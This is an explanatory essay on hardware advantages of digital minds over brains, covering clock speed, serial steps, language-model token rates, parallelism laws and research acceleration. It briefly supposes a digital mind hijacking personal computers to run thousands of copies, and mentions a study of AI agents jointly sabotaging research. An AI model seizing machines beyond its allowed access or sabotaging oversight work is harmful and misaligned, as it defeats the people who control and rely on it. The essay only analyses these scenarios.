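# Hardware determinants of digital intelligence: speed, communication, number of elements, storage and reliability

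## The claim that machines have better hardware than brains

The hardware of a mind is the physical machinery that does its thinking. Human hardware is the brain, a network of somewhat fewer than 100 billion nerve cells, or neurons, and its size, speed and basic layout hardly change over an adult life. A digital mind runs as software on a computer, so its owners can move the same program onto faster chips, or onto more of them. The term "digital mind" covers trained AI systems, such as the language models behind today's chatbots, and emulations, which are programs that would reproduce the workings of a particular brain. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain.

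Many writers on AI hold that this difference in hardware gives machines a large advantage in the long run. The usual reference is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which lists ten advantages available to digital minds, five of which concern hardware. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the list in full. An "element" here is a basic working unit, which in a brain is a neuron or a junction between neurons and in a chip is a transistor or an arithmetic unit.

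| Factor | Brain | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of elements | Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second (200 Hz) | A microprocessor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second (2 GHz), ten million times the rate |
| Internal communication speed | Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second or less | Optical links carry them at up to 300 million metres a second |
| Number of elements | Somewhat fewer than 100 billion neurons, inside a skull | No fixed number; a supercomputer can fill a warehouse or more |
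| Storage capacity | Four or five items in working memory; about a billion bits in long-term memory, on one estimate | A cheap smartphone of 2014 already held about a hundred times that many bits |
| Reliability, lifespan, sensors | Noisy neurons, fatigue within hours, decay within decades | Dependable transistors, no fatigue, room for millions of extra sensors |

These rows are not equally well supported. The first two compare measurable physical rates. The third gives a number for the brain but lists the machine only as having no limit. On storage, Bostrom warned that comparing human working memory with a computer's memory chips would be misleading, and his last row combines largely unrelated items. He also granted that in 2014 the brain's total computing power still compared well with that of digital computers. His case rested on how fast hardware was improving and how much further it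 could improve.

Bostrom mostly collected these points from earlier work. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a popular 2011 essay from Intelligence Explosion, already covered signal speed, the size limit of the skull, and an argument about "serial depth" taken from a 1982 paper by Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard. Some steps in a computation must wait for the result of the previous step (serial computation), while others can run at the same time (parallel computation). Neurons are so slow that a brain reacting within a second has time for only about a hundred steps in a row, so it must get most of its power from doing many things at once. A machine could do many things at once and also run long sequences of steps. The more recent *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from If Anyone Builds It, still makes the hardware comparison, contrasting transistors that switch billions of times a second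 with neurons that fire a hundred times a second.

### Where hardware ends and software begins

Authors differ on what counts as a hardware advantage. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) defines it as any hardware a digital mind has beyond the minimum needed to give it roughly the processing power and memory of a human brain. That minimum is unknown. One method that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, considered in its study of the question gives a range from 10^13 to 10^17 arithmetic operations a second, a factor of ten thousand.

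Sotala lists only two kinds of hardware advantage. One is greater serial power, which lets a mind think faster. Even a 10% advantage would give the faster mind more than an extra month of thinking each year. The other is greater parallel power and memory, which might let a mind pursue more trains of thought at once and weigh more considerations in a decision. He does not list communication speed or reliability separately. Bostrom classes fatigue as a hardware issue, but Sotala treats it as one of motivation. One remedy he describes uses only software. A copy of the mind is saved while it is rested, then restored when the running one tires.

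A newer list comes from Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, ask which advantages of digital intelligence grow as computing power grows, and they name six:

- the speed of input and output
- the speed of internal processing
- the capacity of working memory and memorization
- the freedom to move from one computer to another
- copying without loss
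- the sharing of experience between copies at high bandwidth

The first three overlap with Bostrom's hardware factors. The other three are software properties that become more useful with more hardware. The list again omits reliability, though reliable hardware matters less for a mind that has a perfect backup.

Genewein and colleagues also give two considerations that count against the claim. Analog computation, in which physical quantities such as voltages stand directly for numbers, could in principle use less energy than digital computation. They also report an argument by Neil Lawrence that humans form deep abstractions because they can take in and give out so little information compared with what they process internally. A machine that can exchange far more information with the world might never be under that pressure to abstract. Models trained on human writing do seem to pick up human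 abstractions, but they leave open whether that is enough.

An advantage is due to hardware if it comes from running the same program on a different machine, and to software if it comes from changing the program on the same machine. Bostrom's five software advantages meet the second condition. Programmers can edit a digital mind, duplicate it, give the duplicates a common goal, pass memories between them, and add modules for tasks that humans handle with slow general reasoning.

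Copying depends on both software and hardware. A program is a file, and duplicating a file takes very few resources. Running each copy takes memory and arithmetic, however, so the available hardware limits how many copies can run at once. Sotala estimates this limit for a digital mind that hijacks personal computers. He assumes that it seizes no more machines than the best malware authors of his day could, that each machine has a hundred times the power of a 2012 computer, and that a mind needs 10^13 operations a second. The result is 12,000 copies, or 12 if a mind needs a thousand times as much computing.

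### How a neuron, a chip and a language model work

A neuron keeps a small voltage across its outer membrane. Signals from other neurons push that voltage up or down. When it passes a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charge rushes in, and the voltage spikes and drops back within a few thousandths of a second. The spike travels along the axon, the neuron's output fibre, to synapses, its junctions with other neurons. There it usually triggers the release of chemicals that cross a narrow gap and push the next cell's voltage up or down. A typical neuron has thousands of synapses of differing strength, and much of learning consists of changes in those strengths. After each spike the neuron needs a moment to recover, which limits how often it can fire.

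A transistor is much simpler than a neuron. It is an electrical switch in which the voltage at one terminal controls whether current flows between the other two. A handful of transistors make a logic gate, and many gates make a unit that can add or multiply two numbers. A clock signal synchronizes these units, and a chip's gigahertz figure is the rate of that clock. Bostrom's ratio of ten million compares events of very different size, because one clock tick advances the circuits by one small step, while one firing of a neuron sums up thousands of inputs.

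AI systems run mostly on accelerators, chips such as graphics processors (GPUs) with thousands of arithmetic units that work in parallel. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in floating-point, the usual format for scientific computing. Engineers rate a chip by how many of these it performs per second (FLOP/s). The arithmetic units can only work on numbers read from the accelerator's own memory, and the rate at which the chip can read them is its memory bandwidth.

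A language model consists mainly of parameters, also known as weights: stored numbers that training sets and that hold what the model has learned. It handles text in tokens, which are short words or parts of words, and it produces a new token in a fixed sequence of operations:

1. The system turns each token of the text so far into a list of numbers.
2. It passes these lists through the model's first layer. The accelerator reads that layer's parameters from memory and multiplies the lists by them. Part of this work mixes in information from earlier tokens.
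3. The result goes to the second layer, which has its own parameters, and so on to the last.
4. The last layer's output gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The system picks one, appends it to the text, and begins again.

The system stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. A model's context window is the stretch of text it can take into account at once, and is the closest thing it has to working memory.

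Two parts of this procedure are serial. A layer cannot start until the layer before it has finished, and a new token cannot start until the system has picked the previous one. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* gives a rough estimate of the resulting speed. A typical model might have 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that must happen in order. If each multiplication takes about 100 microseconds, a token takes 20 milliseconds and the model writes 50 tokens a second, which is not far from the speed at which people read. The 100-microsecond figure assumes that the operator wants to keep the arithmetic units busy, and an operator willing to leave part of the chip idle can go faster. When the model reads a text, the system can process the tokens in parallel because they are all available from the start. This is how today's models can take in several books in seconds,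 as Genewein and colleagues note, and then write their answer one token at a time.

Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. They divide most of each layer into blocks, or "experts", and a small routing component picks a few of them each time. The parameters used for a token are called the active parameters. Designers build models this way because a larger total lets the model store more, while the reading and arithmetic for each token grow only with the active parameters. However, all the parameters must stay in memory because the next token may use different blocks.

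Latency, the delay before data arrives, is easily confused with bandwidth, the amount that arrives per second. Suppose a lorry carries 10,000 books to a city eight hours away, while someone reads one book aloud to a listener there over the telephone. The listener hears the first word almost at once, but an 80,000-word book takes about nine hours to read. The lorry delivers nothing for eight hours, then all 10,000 books. The telephone has low latency but very low bandwidth, while the lorry has high latency and high bandwidth. Adding lorries increases the bandwidth but doesn't shorten the delay. Similarly, engineers can often increase the bandwidth of hardware by adding wires, but distance and the speed of light set a minimum latency.

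The example system is a hypothetical machine used here to illustrate these quantities. Its model has one trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active for any token. Each parameter takes up 8 bits, or one byte, so the model fills 1,000 gigabytes (GB). The model is split across eight accelerators, each with 192 GB of memory and a memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes (TB) a second. Together they have 1,536 GB, which leaves 536 GB for key-value caches and other working data, and they can read 64 TB a second. Each token of a single text requires reading 50 GB of parameters. Because the model is split, the accelerators must also pass results to one another as they work.

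### Three ways for a mind to become more capable

Better hardware could let the mind running on it do the same thinking faster, do more of it at once, or have thoughts that were previously out of reach. These improvements correspond to Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that work together, and it excels at tasks that can be split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, just as humans can do work that other animals cannot. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on these forms, makes the same distinction with baking: a better baker may bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better cakes.

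Speed is generally more useful than having more minds work in parallel. In the guide's example, a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching side by side would be only a little faster than one. A fast mind can also do the parts of a divided task one after another, without having to brief anyone. The guide allows one exception, which is that groups often have varied knowledge and approaches, but a single fast mind could vary its approach too.

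Operators can trade the number of copies against their speed, within limits. Situational Awareness' *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a 2024 forecast, imagines a fleet of automated researchers that run at about five times human speed, and supposes that its owners could reach about a hundred times human speed by running "only" a million of them, with some loss of efficiency. How far this trade can go depends on how much of the work can be done in parallel. Under Amdahl's law, which Sotala cites, *n* processors speed up a task by a factor of 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*) if a fraction *f* of it can run in parallel. With *f* at 90%, a thousand processors make the task about ten times faster, and a million do hardly any better. Sotala adds John Gustafson's qualification that in practice people use extra processors to take on bigger problems, and that mostly the parallel part of a problem grows.

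Adding more minds may also produce less than proportional gains. A commenter on the reading-group guide counted the entries in four lists of major advances and reported that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude (factors of ten) between 1800 and 2000. He blamed organisation, saying that science cannot absorb what its members produce. A physicist replied that the easy discoveries are made first, and described how experiments on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, went from simple to very hard within a few years. The count is not shown on the page and fits both explanations, so it is weak evidence for either. Digital copies that share what they learn might avoid a failure of organisation, but they would still run out of easy discoveries, and would do so sooner than humans.

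The third kind of gain is the hardest to tie to hardware. Bostrom opens his list by remarking that small changes in brain volume and wiring separate humans from other apes, and Sotala cites studies in which brain size correlates with intelligence among rats, among humans and across species. But by Bostrom's figures, the human brain is about three and a half times the size of a chimpanzee's and one-fifth the size of a sperm whale's, so size alone cannot have made mathematics possible. A commentary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) on Sotala's paper raises a similar concern about the whole argument, which is that machines' advantages must also be of the right kind to support the conclusions people draw from them.

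For each of Bostrom's factors, we need to ask which of the three gains it brings and how large that gain is. Faster elements should bring faster thinking, but a language model spends a great many clock cycles on each token, and it is unclear how much of the ten-million-fold ratio remains. The value of fast communication may lie in letting more elements work together as one mind. More elements plainly allow more thinking at once, but whether they also allow better thinking is an open question. Storage looks like the best candidate for new kinds of thought, since Bostrom suggests that a mind with a larger working memory might simply see relationships that humans have to work out laboriously. Reliability fits the scheme least well, because it doesn't make a machine quicker or cleverer at any given moment, though it should let the machine finish longer pieces of work before an error spoils the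 result.

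## Speed of computation

Bostrom's first comparison is between a neuron at 200 Hz and a processor at 2 GHz, which makes machines ten million times as fast as brains. If thinking sped up by the same factor, a digital mind would get through a year of human thought in about three seconds. No existing system comes close to that, because a thought takes a very large number of clock cycles. Large language models ordinarily produce about 50 tokens a second. At that speed, a 2 GHz chip completes 40 million clock cycles in the 20 milliseconds each token takes, while a neuron can fire four times in that period.

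During those ticks, the hardware does arithmetic and waits for data. In the example system, each token takes about 100 billion operations, one multiplication and one addition for each of the 50 billion active parameters.

### The hundred-step argument

Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard's 1982 argument counts sequential steps, a fairer unit than the clock tick. A neuron needs a few milliseconds to gather its inputs and fire, and people can recognise a face in about half a second. At 5 milliseconds a step, the brain has time for 100 sequential steps to recognise a face. Most neurons fire well below their peak rate, and in the passage that AI Impacts reprints, Bostrom suggests that the real number may be only a few dozen.

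A typical language model of 100 layers takes about 200 large steps in sequence to produce one token, roughly as many as the brain takes in one second. By this measure, a model that writes 50 tokens a second would think about 50 times as fast as a person. The analogy is loose, since nobody has shown that a layer does as much as one round of neural firing, but a speedup of 50 is still far more believable than one of ten million.

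The hundred-step limit applies only to quick reactions. Someone who works on a proof for a week has time for tens of millions of steps, and carries results from one to the next in memory or on paper. Bostrom argues that brains are bad at such long sequences of steps. Many of the most useful algorithms are hard to split into parallel parts, and he expects that a mind that combined brain-like pattern-matching with fast serial processing would handle many tasks far more efficiently. A language model that can write and run programs already has a crude version of this combination, since it can pass a long calculation to an ordinary processor, where the full clock rate matters.

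### The least time per token

To write a token, an accelerator must read every active parameter from its memory. That sets a minimum time:

minimum time per token = (active parameters × bytes per parameter) ÷ total memory bandwidth

The example system takes about 0.8 milliseconds per token to read 50 GB of parameters at 64 TB a second, so it can write at most about 1,300 tokens a second for a single user. Storing the parameters at 4 bits each would halve this time, usually with a small loss of accuracy. The system also has to read the key-value cache for the text so far, and a 10 GB cache would lower the maximum from 1,300 to about 1,070 tokens a second.

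The arithmetic takes much less time than reading the parameters. Suppose each of the eight accelerators performs 10^15 operations a second, which is a low figure for such a chip. Together they finish the 100 billion operations for a token in about 0.01 milliseconds, so their arithmetic units would be idle more than 98% of the time, until the next parameters arrive. They would be idle much less when processing a prompt, because one read of the parameters serves all of the prompt's tokens.

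Customers normally get tokens more slowly than the hardware could produce them for one user, mostly because operators serve many users at once. Sharing keeps expensive chips busy and lets one read of a parameter produce tokens for several users, but different users' tokens need different experts. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026), a benchmark that used close to a thousand GPUs, profiled DeepSeek R1, an open model that picks 8 of 256 experts in each layer for each token. With about 32 requests running together, the system needed 50–60% of the experts in every layer. If the example system served enough users to need all of its experts at every step, it would have to read the full 1,000 GB each time. That would take 16 milliseconds and limit each user to 64 tokens a second instead of 1,300.

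In speculative decoding, a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, as if it were reading a prompt. When the guesses are right, the system produces several tokens in roughly the time it would take to produce one. Multi-token prediction does the same without a second model, by training the large model to make its own guesses. Patel and colleagues found that on one of Nvidia's newest systems, at 150 tokens a second per user, multi-token prediction cut the cost of running DeepSeek R1 from about $2.35 to about $0.11 per million tokens. The saving shrinks when many users share the machine, because there is less idle computing capacity for checking guesses.

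### Speeds measured in 2026

People speak at roughly 150 words a minute and read silently at roughly 240. At about three-quarters of a word per token, speech comes to 3 tokens a second and reading to 5. (*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* put 50 tokens a second near human reading speed, but it is closer to ten times that.)

Ordinary accelerators deliver tens to low hundreds of tokens per second to each user. Patel and colleagues looked at companies that rent out DeepSeek R1 and found that a mid-range one delivered about 35. Nebius's fast tier delivered 167. With 37 billion active parameters at 4 bits each, the formula gives a limit of almost 3,500 tokens per second on hardware like the example system's, so even the fast tier ran at about 5% of the limit.

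Customers can pay for more speed on the same chips. Anthropic's fast mode produces output up to 2.5 times faster from the same model, with little effect on the wait for the first token, according to its *Fast mode* documentation. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reported that the mode cost up to six times the standard price at launch in early 2026. The price was $150 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 and is $40 for the later Opus 5.5. Patel and colleagues showed that sharing each machine among fewer users would be enough to provide this speed, without the new hardware that some users guessed it needed. In their measurements of DeepSeek R1, going from 50 to 125 tokens a second, also a factor of 2.5, raised the cost about sevenfold.

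The number of users a chip can serve at a given speed depends heavily on the model. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview*, with data to July 2026, measures each chip's total output at a fixed speed of 75 tokens a second per user. An Nvidia B200 running Qwen3.5 (397 billion parameters) produced 1,244 tokens a second, enough for 16 users. Running DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.6 trillion parameters), it produced 255, enough for three.

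The highest speeds come from chips that keep the parameters right beside the arithmetic units. Cerebras makes a single chip out of an entire silicon wafer. According to Cerebras (2026), each wafer holds 44 GB of memory with a total bandwidth of 21,000 TB a second, more than 300 times that of the example system's eight accelerators. Large models need many wafers, and each token passes through them in turn. By the vendor's figure, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol generates up to 750 tokens a second on these chips. In a May 2026 measurement by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, reported by VentureBeat, Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, ran at 981 tokens a second on Cerebras. That was nearly seven times the speed of the next-fastest provider and more than 65 times that of the slowest. Smaller models are faster still. Cerebras claims 3,000 tokens a second for gpt-oss-120b, which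 has 120 billion parameters (insideHPC, *Cerebras Reports 3,000 Tokens Per Second Inference on OpenAI gpt-oss-120b Model*, 2025).

The speeds of large proprietary models on ordinary hardware can be estimated indirectly. Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) describes its service as 11 times as fast as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5 times as fast as Claude Opus 4.8 in fast mode, based on speeds reported by Artificial Analysis. If the Cerebras service runs at 750 tokens per second, Fable 5 ran at about 68 and Opus 4.8 at about 150.

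| | Tokens a second | Compared with reading |
|---|---|---|
| Human speech | about 3 | 0.6 times |
| Human silent reading | about 5 | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1, middling provider | 35 | 7 times |
| Claude Fable 5 (implied) | about 68 | 14 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8, fast mode (implied) | about 150 | 30 times |
| DeepSeek R1, fast tier | 167 | 33 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras | up to 750 | 150 times |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras | 981 | about 200 times |
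| gpt-oss-120b on Cerebras | 3,000 | 600 times |

The wafer chips have largely removed the memory limit. Even reading all trillion parameters of the example model for every token would take them under 50 microseconds, which would allow about 20,000 tokens a second. The speeds for very large models are twenty times lower, so something else must now be limiting them. The causes are probably the layers, which still run one after another, the delays between chips, and the operator's choice to serve several customers at once.

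A token also doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of thinking. A model may use thousands of tokens on a problem that a person solves at a glance, or resolve in one paragraph a question that would take a person all afternoon. The table compares only rates of output, so a model that produces text at 150 times reading speed doesn't necessarily finish its work 150 times as fast as a person.

### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

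Whole tasks speed up by less than token output does. Cerebras ran the 2,500 expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam on both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.6 Sol took 11 hours and 11 minutes, and Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes. GPT-5.6 Sol was therefore 7 times as fast on the whole test, though its output speed was 11 times as high. The two models may have written answers of different lengths, which would also affect these times. In a fairer test, Cerebras gave the same model professional tasks, such as legal and engineering documents, on its own chips and on OpenAI's standard service. The model finished 5.6 times as fast on the Cerebras chips. An agent doing this kind of work also opens files and waits for programs to run, and faster token output doesn't shorten those steps.

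Amdahl's law describes how the part of a job that is not sped up limits the speed of the whole. It applies to any improvement that affects only part of a job, not just to extra processors. If 95% of a job can run in parallel, ten processors make it 6.9 times as fast, a hundred make it 16.8 times as fast, and a thousand make it 19.6 times as fast. An infinite number would make it 20 times as fast, because the remaining 5% would still take as long as before.

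Amdahl's ceiling on speedup assumes a job of fixed size, but Gustafson replied in 1988 that people use bigger computers for bigger problems. A weather service with a hundred times the processors would use them to compute a forecast on a finer grid, rather than to finish the same forecast sooner. Gustafson therefore measured the parallel share of the running time on the larger machine. If that share is 95%, a hundred processors do 0.05 + 0.95 × 100, or about 95, times as much work as one processor would in the same period. Both laws are correct, but Amdahl's applies when a particular problem must be solved quickly, and Gustafson's when the problem grows with the machine. Extra processors will therefore let a digital mind consider more in the time available, but they may not let it reach its next conclusion sooner.

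### Why some thinking has to happen in order

The length of the serial part depends on the problem. In *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, a 2018 paper on the economics of fast computing, Sandberg describes it as the critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each needs the result of the one before. Adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions on one processor. With 512 processors, the critical path is ten steps long, because the processors can add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on until one number is left. Other calculations can't be shortened this way. Sandberg gives the example of three bodies moving under one another's gravity, where a program has to know where they are now before it can work out where they go next.

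Computer scientists have good reasons to believe, but have not proved, that some problems are inherently serial, so that no rearrangement would make their critical paths short. Sandberg adds that hard limits on whole classes of problems can be misleading in practice, since programs often do well by approximating or by exploiting special features of the cases people care about.

Serial problems are difficult for a transformer, the design behind today's language models, because its number of layers is fixed. Suppose five people sit in five chairs and follow a list of instructions, each of which reshuffles the seating, and the problem is to work out who ends up in chair three. A person would go down the list and keep track. Parallel processors could merge neighbouring instructions in pairs, as in the addition example, but the number of rounds would still grow with the length of the list. A transformer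 that must answer straight away has the same number of layers for a thousand instructions as for five. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that such a model can solve only problems that suitable circuits of fixed depth can solve. If a widely held but unproven conjecture is true, the chairs problem isn't one of them. A wider model would do more work in each layer but would have the same limit.

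Writing out intermediate steps gets around this. If the model writes down the seating after each instruction, the system feeds that text back in at the first layer, and the next token gets another pass through all the layers. A model with a hundred layers that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning can therefore perform up to a million layer-steps in sequence. In a second paper, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a model can solve problems like the one with the chairs if the number of written steps is proportional to the length of the input. If the number of steps may grow as any fixed power of the input length, the model can in principle solve everything that an ordinary computer can solve in time bounded by a fixed power of that length. The proofs show only that suitable parameters exist, and training might never find them.

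Experiments agree with the theory on small, artificial problems. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Zhiyuan Li and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on tasks that are hard to do in parallel, including reshuffling of this kind. Writing out steps raised accuracy greatly, especially in models with few layers, which in theory need the steps most.

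On realistic problems, longer reasoning helps only up to a point. For *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 worked examples of reasoning. Whenever the model was about to stop, they replaced the stop marker with the word "Wait" to make it continue, and it often found its own mistakes. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, its score rose from 50% to 57%. The AIME set has 30 problems, so this is only two more right answers, too few to measure the effect precisely. Gains flattened out by about the sixth "Wait", and beyond that the model could start repeating itself. The levelling off is easier to believe than the exact size of the gain, because a model that repeats itself gains nothing from more steps. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), by Aryo Gema and colleagues, describes tasks designed so that models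 do worse the longer they reason, such as simple counting questions padded with irrelevant detail.

Faster hardware can give users better answers as well as quicker ones. If a user will wait one minute, a service that writes 35 tokens a second has time for 2,100 tokens of reasoning, and one that writes 750 has time for 45,000. The faster service gives a better answer if the model can still benefit from the extra reasoning. Once the gains level off, it only gives the same answer sooner.

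### What speed is worth

Sandberg argues that speed matters only relative to something else, since nobody would notice if everything sped up equally. He calls the effect of computers speeding up relative to the rest of the world "time compression". The most obvious benefit is more output per hour, but he gives more weight to cases in which a result has to come before some other event, because there a small gain in speed can make something new possible. Japan's earthquake warning system can stop trains before the shock wave reaches them only because detection, transmission and braking together take less time than the wave takes to arrive. The sensors in a car have 15 to 30 milliseconds after a crash begins to determine whether to fire the airbag. Once a system is fast enough to meet such a deadline, extra speed brings smaller improvements.

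Stable control also depends on speed. A helmsman who reacts too slowly oversteers, and the boat swings from side to side. The system settles down when the controller is fast enough to track what it controls, but can become unstable again if what it controls speeds up too. Speed also matters in competition, where being first may matter more than being good. Sandberg cites claims that a one-millisecond lead in share trading is worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

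Sandberg borrows Bostrom's point that most discoveries would eventually be made by somebody, so a discoverer deserves credit only for how much sooner the answer came. If a cure arrives ten years early, for example, its discoverer deserves credit for the people it cures in those ten years. On this view, a very fast mind is most valuable where an early answer matters a lot and the delay comes from thinking rather than from waiting for data.

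He also gives reasons why the outside world will not keep pace. A camera that takes pictures a thousand times as often gets a thousandth of the light for each one, and past some rate it records mostly noise. Motors and limbs are slow too, and a 2 GHz processor runs through a billion cycles in the half second a robot arm takes to move. A mind that can decide in a microsecond must still wait for information or guess without it. In any conversation the slowest participant sets the pace, which gives fast systems a reason to deal mainly with one another.

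That last point worries Sandberg because people are usually the slowest participants. Human pilots already limit the performance of drone systems, but moral judgement takes time. Stock exchanges handle the mismatch in speed with automatic circuit-breakers that halt trading when prices move too sharply. These catch only the problems their designers foresaw, so they can create a false sense of security.

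A mind that differed from a human's only in running a thousand times as fast would experience a year in under nine hours of our time. It could learn a new field overnight and finish in a morning any work that a person could do alone at a desk in a few months. This scenario is worth taking seriously because it assumes only ordinary human ability and faster hardware, and because much valuable work, in mathematics or programming for example, consists mostly of one person thinking. Sotala also expects the advantage to be greatest in decisions made under time pressure. If such minds worked on developing faster hardware, each generation might arrive sooner than the last, an idea known as the speed explosion, although he notes that the time needed to build the machines could limit this.

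The fast mind would still have limits. A 30-second wait for someone to answer its question would feel like more than eight hours, and a week-long experiment would feel like nineteen years. The mind would also share every blind spot of the human it resembles, and it might fail to solve problems that people fail to solve in a lifetime. Today's language models aren't minds of this kind, because they are much better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

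### Work that has to wait

Research is the most important test, because many forecasts assume that fast AI researchers would speed it up. Kwa (2026) reports an exercise in which three staff at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent two hours acting out two working days with imaginary AI agents. Under the rules, the agents had a 50% chance of completing well-defined tasks that would take a skilled person 200 hours, and they ran twice as fast as the fast mode of Claude Opus 4.6. Most participants estimated that they had done three to five times as much work as they would have with the real tools of February 2026. Kwa warns that these estimates may be optimistic.

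More useful is his sketch of a whole project in such a world, a study of whether AI agents could sabotage research together. It takes 42 days. The agents work for about 8 hours of that, and the other 1,000 hours go on things such as

- waiting ten days for access to an unreleased model
- running the tests, which takes five days for public models alone
- getting people to check a sample of the results (six days)
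- waiting two weeks for an AI company to review the findings before publication

If the agents became infinitely fast, the project would finish less than 1% sooner, because their work already takes up so little of its time. They build in three hours what Kwa says took more than two weeks in 2024.

As Kwa expects, people would adapt by running several projects side by side and starting long experiments before they knew whether they needed them. Tom Cunningham, who also took part, suggests that agents could predict much of what people are waiting for, such as a colleague's comments or the outcome of a survey, so that researchers can improve their work before asking for the comments or running the survey. This would replace some waiting with thinking, which a fast mind can do plenty of. It works only as far as the predictions are good, and an experiment with an easily predicted result was probably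 not very useful.

Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), come at the question from the other side. Many people doubt that faster researchers would help much, because the computing power for experiments would still be limited. Greenblatt, the main author, asks them to imagine slower researchers instead. He describes three AI companies that get the same total computing over the period, measured in years of work by an H100, a common accelerator:

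| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Like today's leading companies after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

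Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. AutomatedCorp is an imagined company with 200,000 AI researchers, each working 50 times as fast as a human. If SlowCorp makes a tenth as much progress as NormalCorp, he argues, then AutomatedCorp should make at least ten times as much as NormalCorp, and his best guess is 20 times. Anyone who thinks that SlowCorp would make far less progress than NormalCorp, but that AutomatedCorp would make only slightly more, needs to explain why extra speed stops helping at the present speed of human thought. Aliens who thought 50 times as slowly as we do could wrongly make the same claim about their own speed.

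This argument is good evidence against the view that faster researchers would make almost no difference, but it is a much weaker way to get a number, because both factors are guesses. AutomatedCorp's staff are 50 times as fast, 50 times as numerous and much more talented, yet Greenblatt guesses that all this together would yield only a factor of 20. The speed figure of 50 also includes a factor of three for working around the clock and something for better coordination, so it isn't purely a hardware gain.

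Greenblatt accepts that the choice of a week probably makes SlowCorp look worse than it should, because people need time to get started. He made the cut in staff much smaller than the increase because large teams waste effort. An economist might object that companies have already balanced their spending on staff and computing, so losing one hurts more than gaining it helps, as with a wheat farmer who has land but no water. Greenblatt answers that computing for AI research grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2025 and stayed useful throughout, so its value can't depend that heavily on keeping the two in balance.

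Commenters on *Slow corporations* disputed that answer. One argued that progress is limited by the number of experiments near the size of the largest current models, because ideas that work in small models often fail in large ones. Those experiments grew in size along with the available computing, so their number may hardly have changed since 2012, and the record since then would not show what happens when they run short. Greenblatt responds that a company with very fast researchers could aim for a smaller model and run many experiments near that size. He estimates that this would mean giving up a factor of about a thousand in training computation, equivalent to a bit over four years of progress in algorithms, which fast researchers might make up.

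Another commenter pointed out that SlowCorp has 625,000 H100s for each researcher and couldn't finish a normal training run in its week. Today's methods suit today's mix of people and machines. A company that had always had SlowCorp's mix would have developed other methods, and would do much better than one suddenly given it. This seems right, and it weakens the inference, because part of SlowCorp's handicap is then the shock of the change, which has no counterpart when research speeds up. A third commenter thought a factor of ten more likely than 20, because a thousand research groups working in parallel might find the same 20 insights 50 times over.

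AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected faster labour to help small experiments most, since these are limited mainly by the time it takes to write the code. Large experiments depend on computing power. Labour could still save some computing power by catching bugs and stopping failed runs early, but the researchers disagreed about whether the saving would be small or very large. They were also unsure how far many small experiments could replace a few large ones, which is also the point on which Greenblatt and his critics disagree.

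By Amdahl's law, research can speed up by a factor of 20 only if no more than 5% of present research time goes to things that fast thinking doesn't shorten. In Kwa's imagined project, such things take up more than 99% of the calendar time. The two cases differ partly because Kwa's agents have already done most of the speeding up, and partly because an AI company doesn't need outside permission to test its own models. But 5% is still a demanding condition for a field that depends on experiments. Forecasters were also doubtful. In a survey published by METR (2025), the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would triple the rate of progress, measured as growth in effective computing power, by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record of prediction) gave 8%.

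## Communication speed

Fast elements help a mind only if the signals they need arrive in time. Axons carry signals through the brain at 120 metres a second at most, and usually far more slowly. Signals in a machine travel at a large fraction of the speed of light, but switches, software and queues add delays.

### How delay shapes the brain

A spike travels along a bare axon because the voltage change at each patch of membrane opens the channels in the next patch. Bare axons conduct at less than 1 metre a second. Many other axons are wrapped in a fatty insulation called myelin, which has small gaps. Signals travel much faster along these axons because only the membrane at the gaps has to fire. In insulated axons, speed rises roughly in proportion to thickness, and an axon 10 micrometres (a hundredth of a millimetre) across carries signals at about 50 metres a second.

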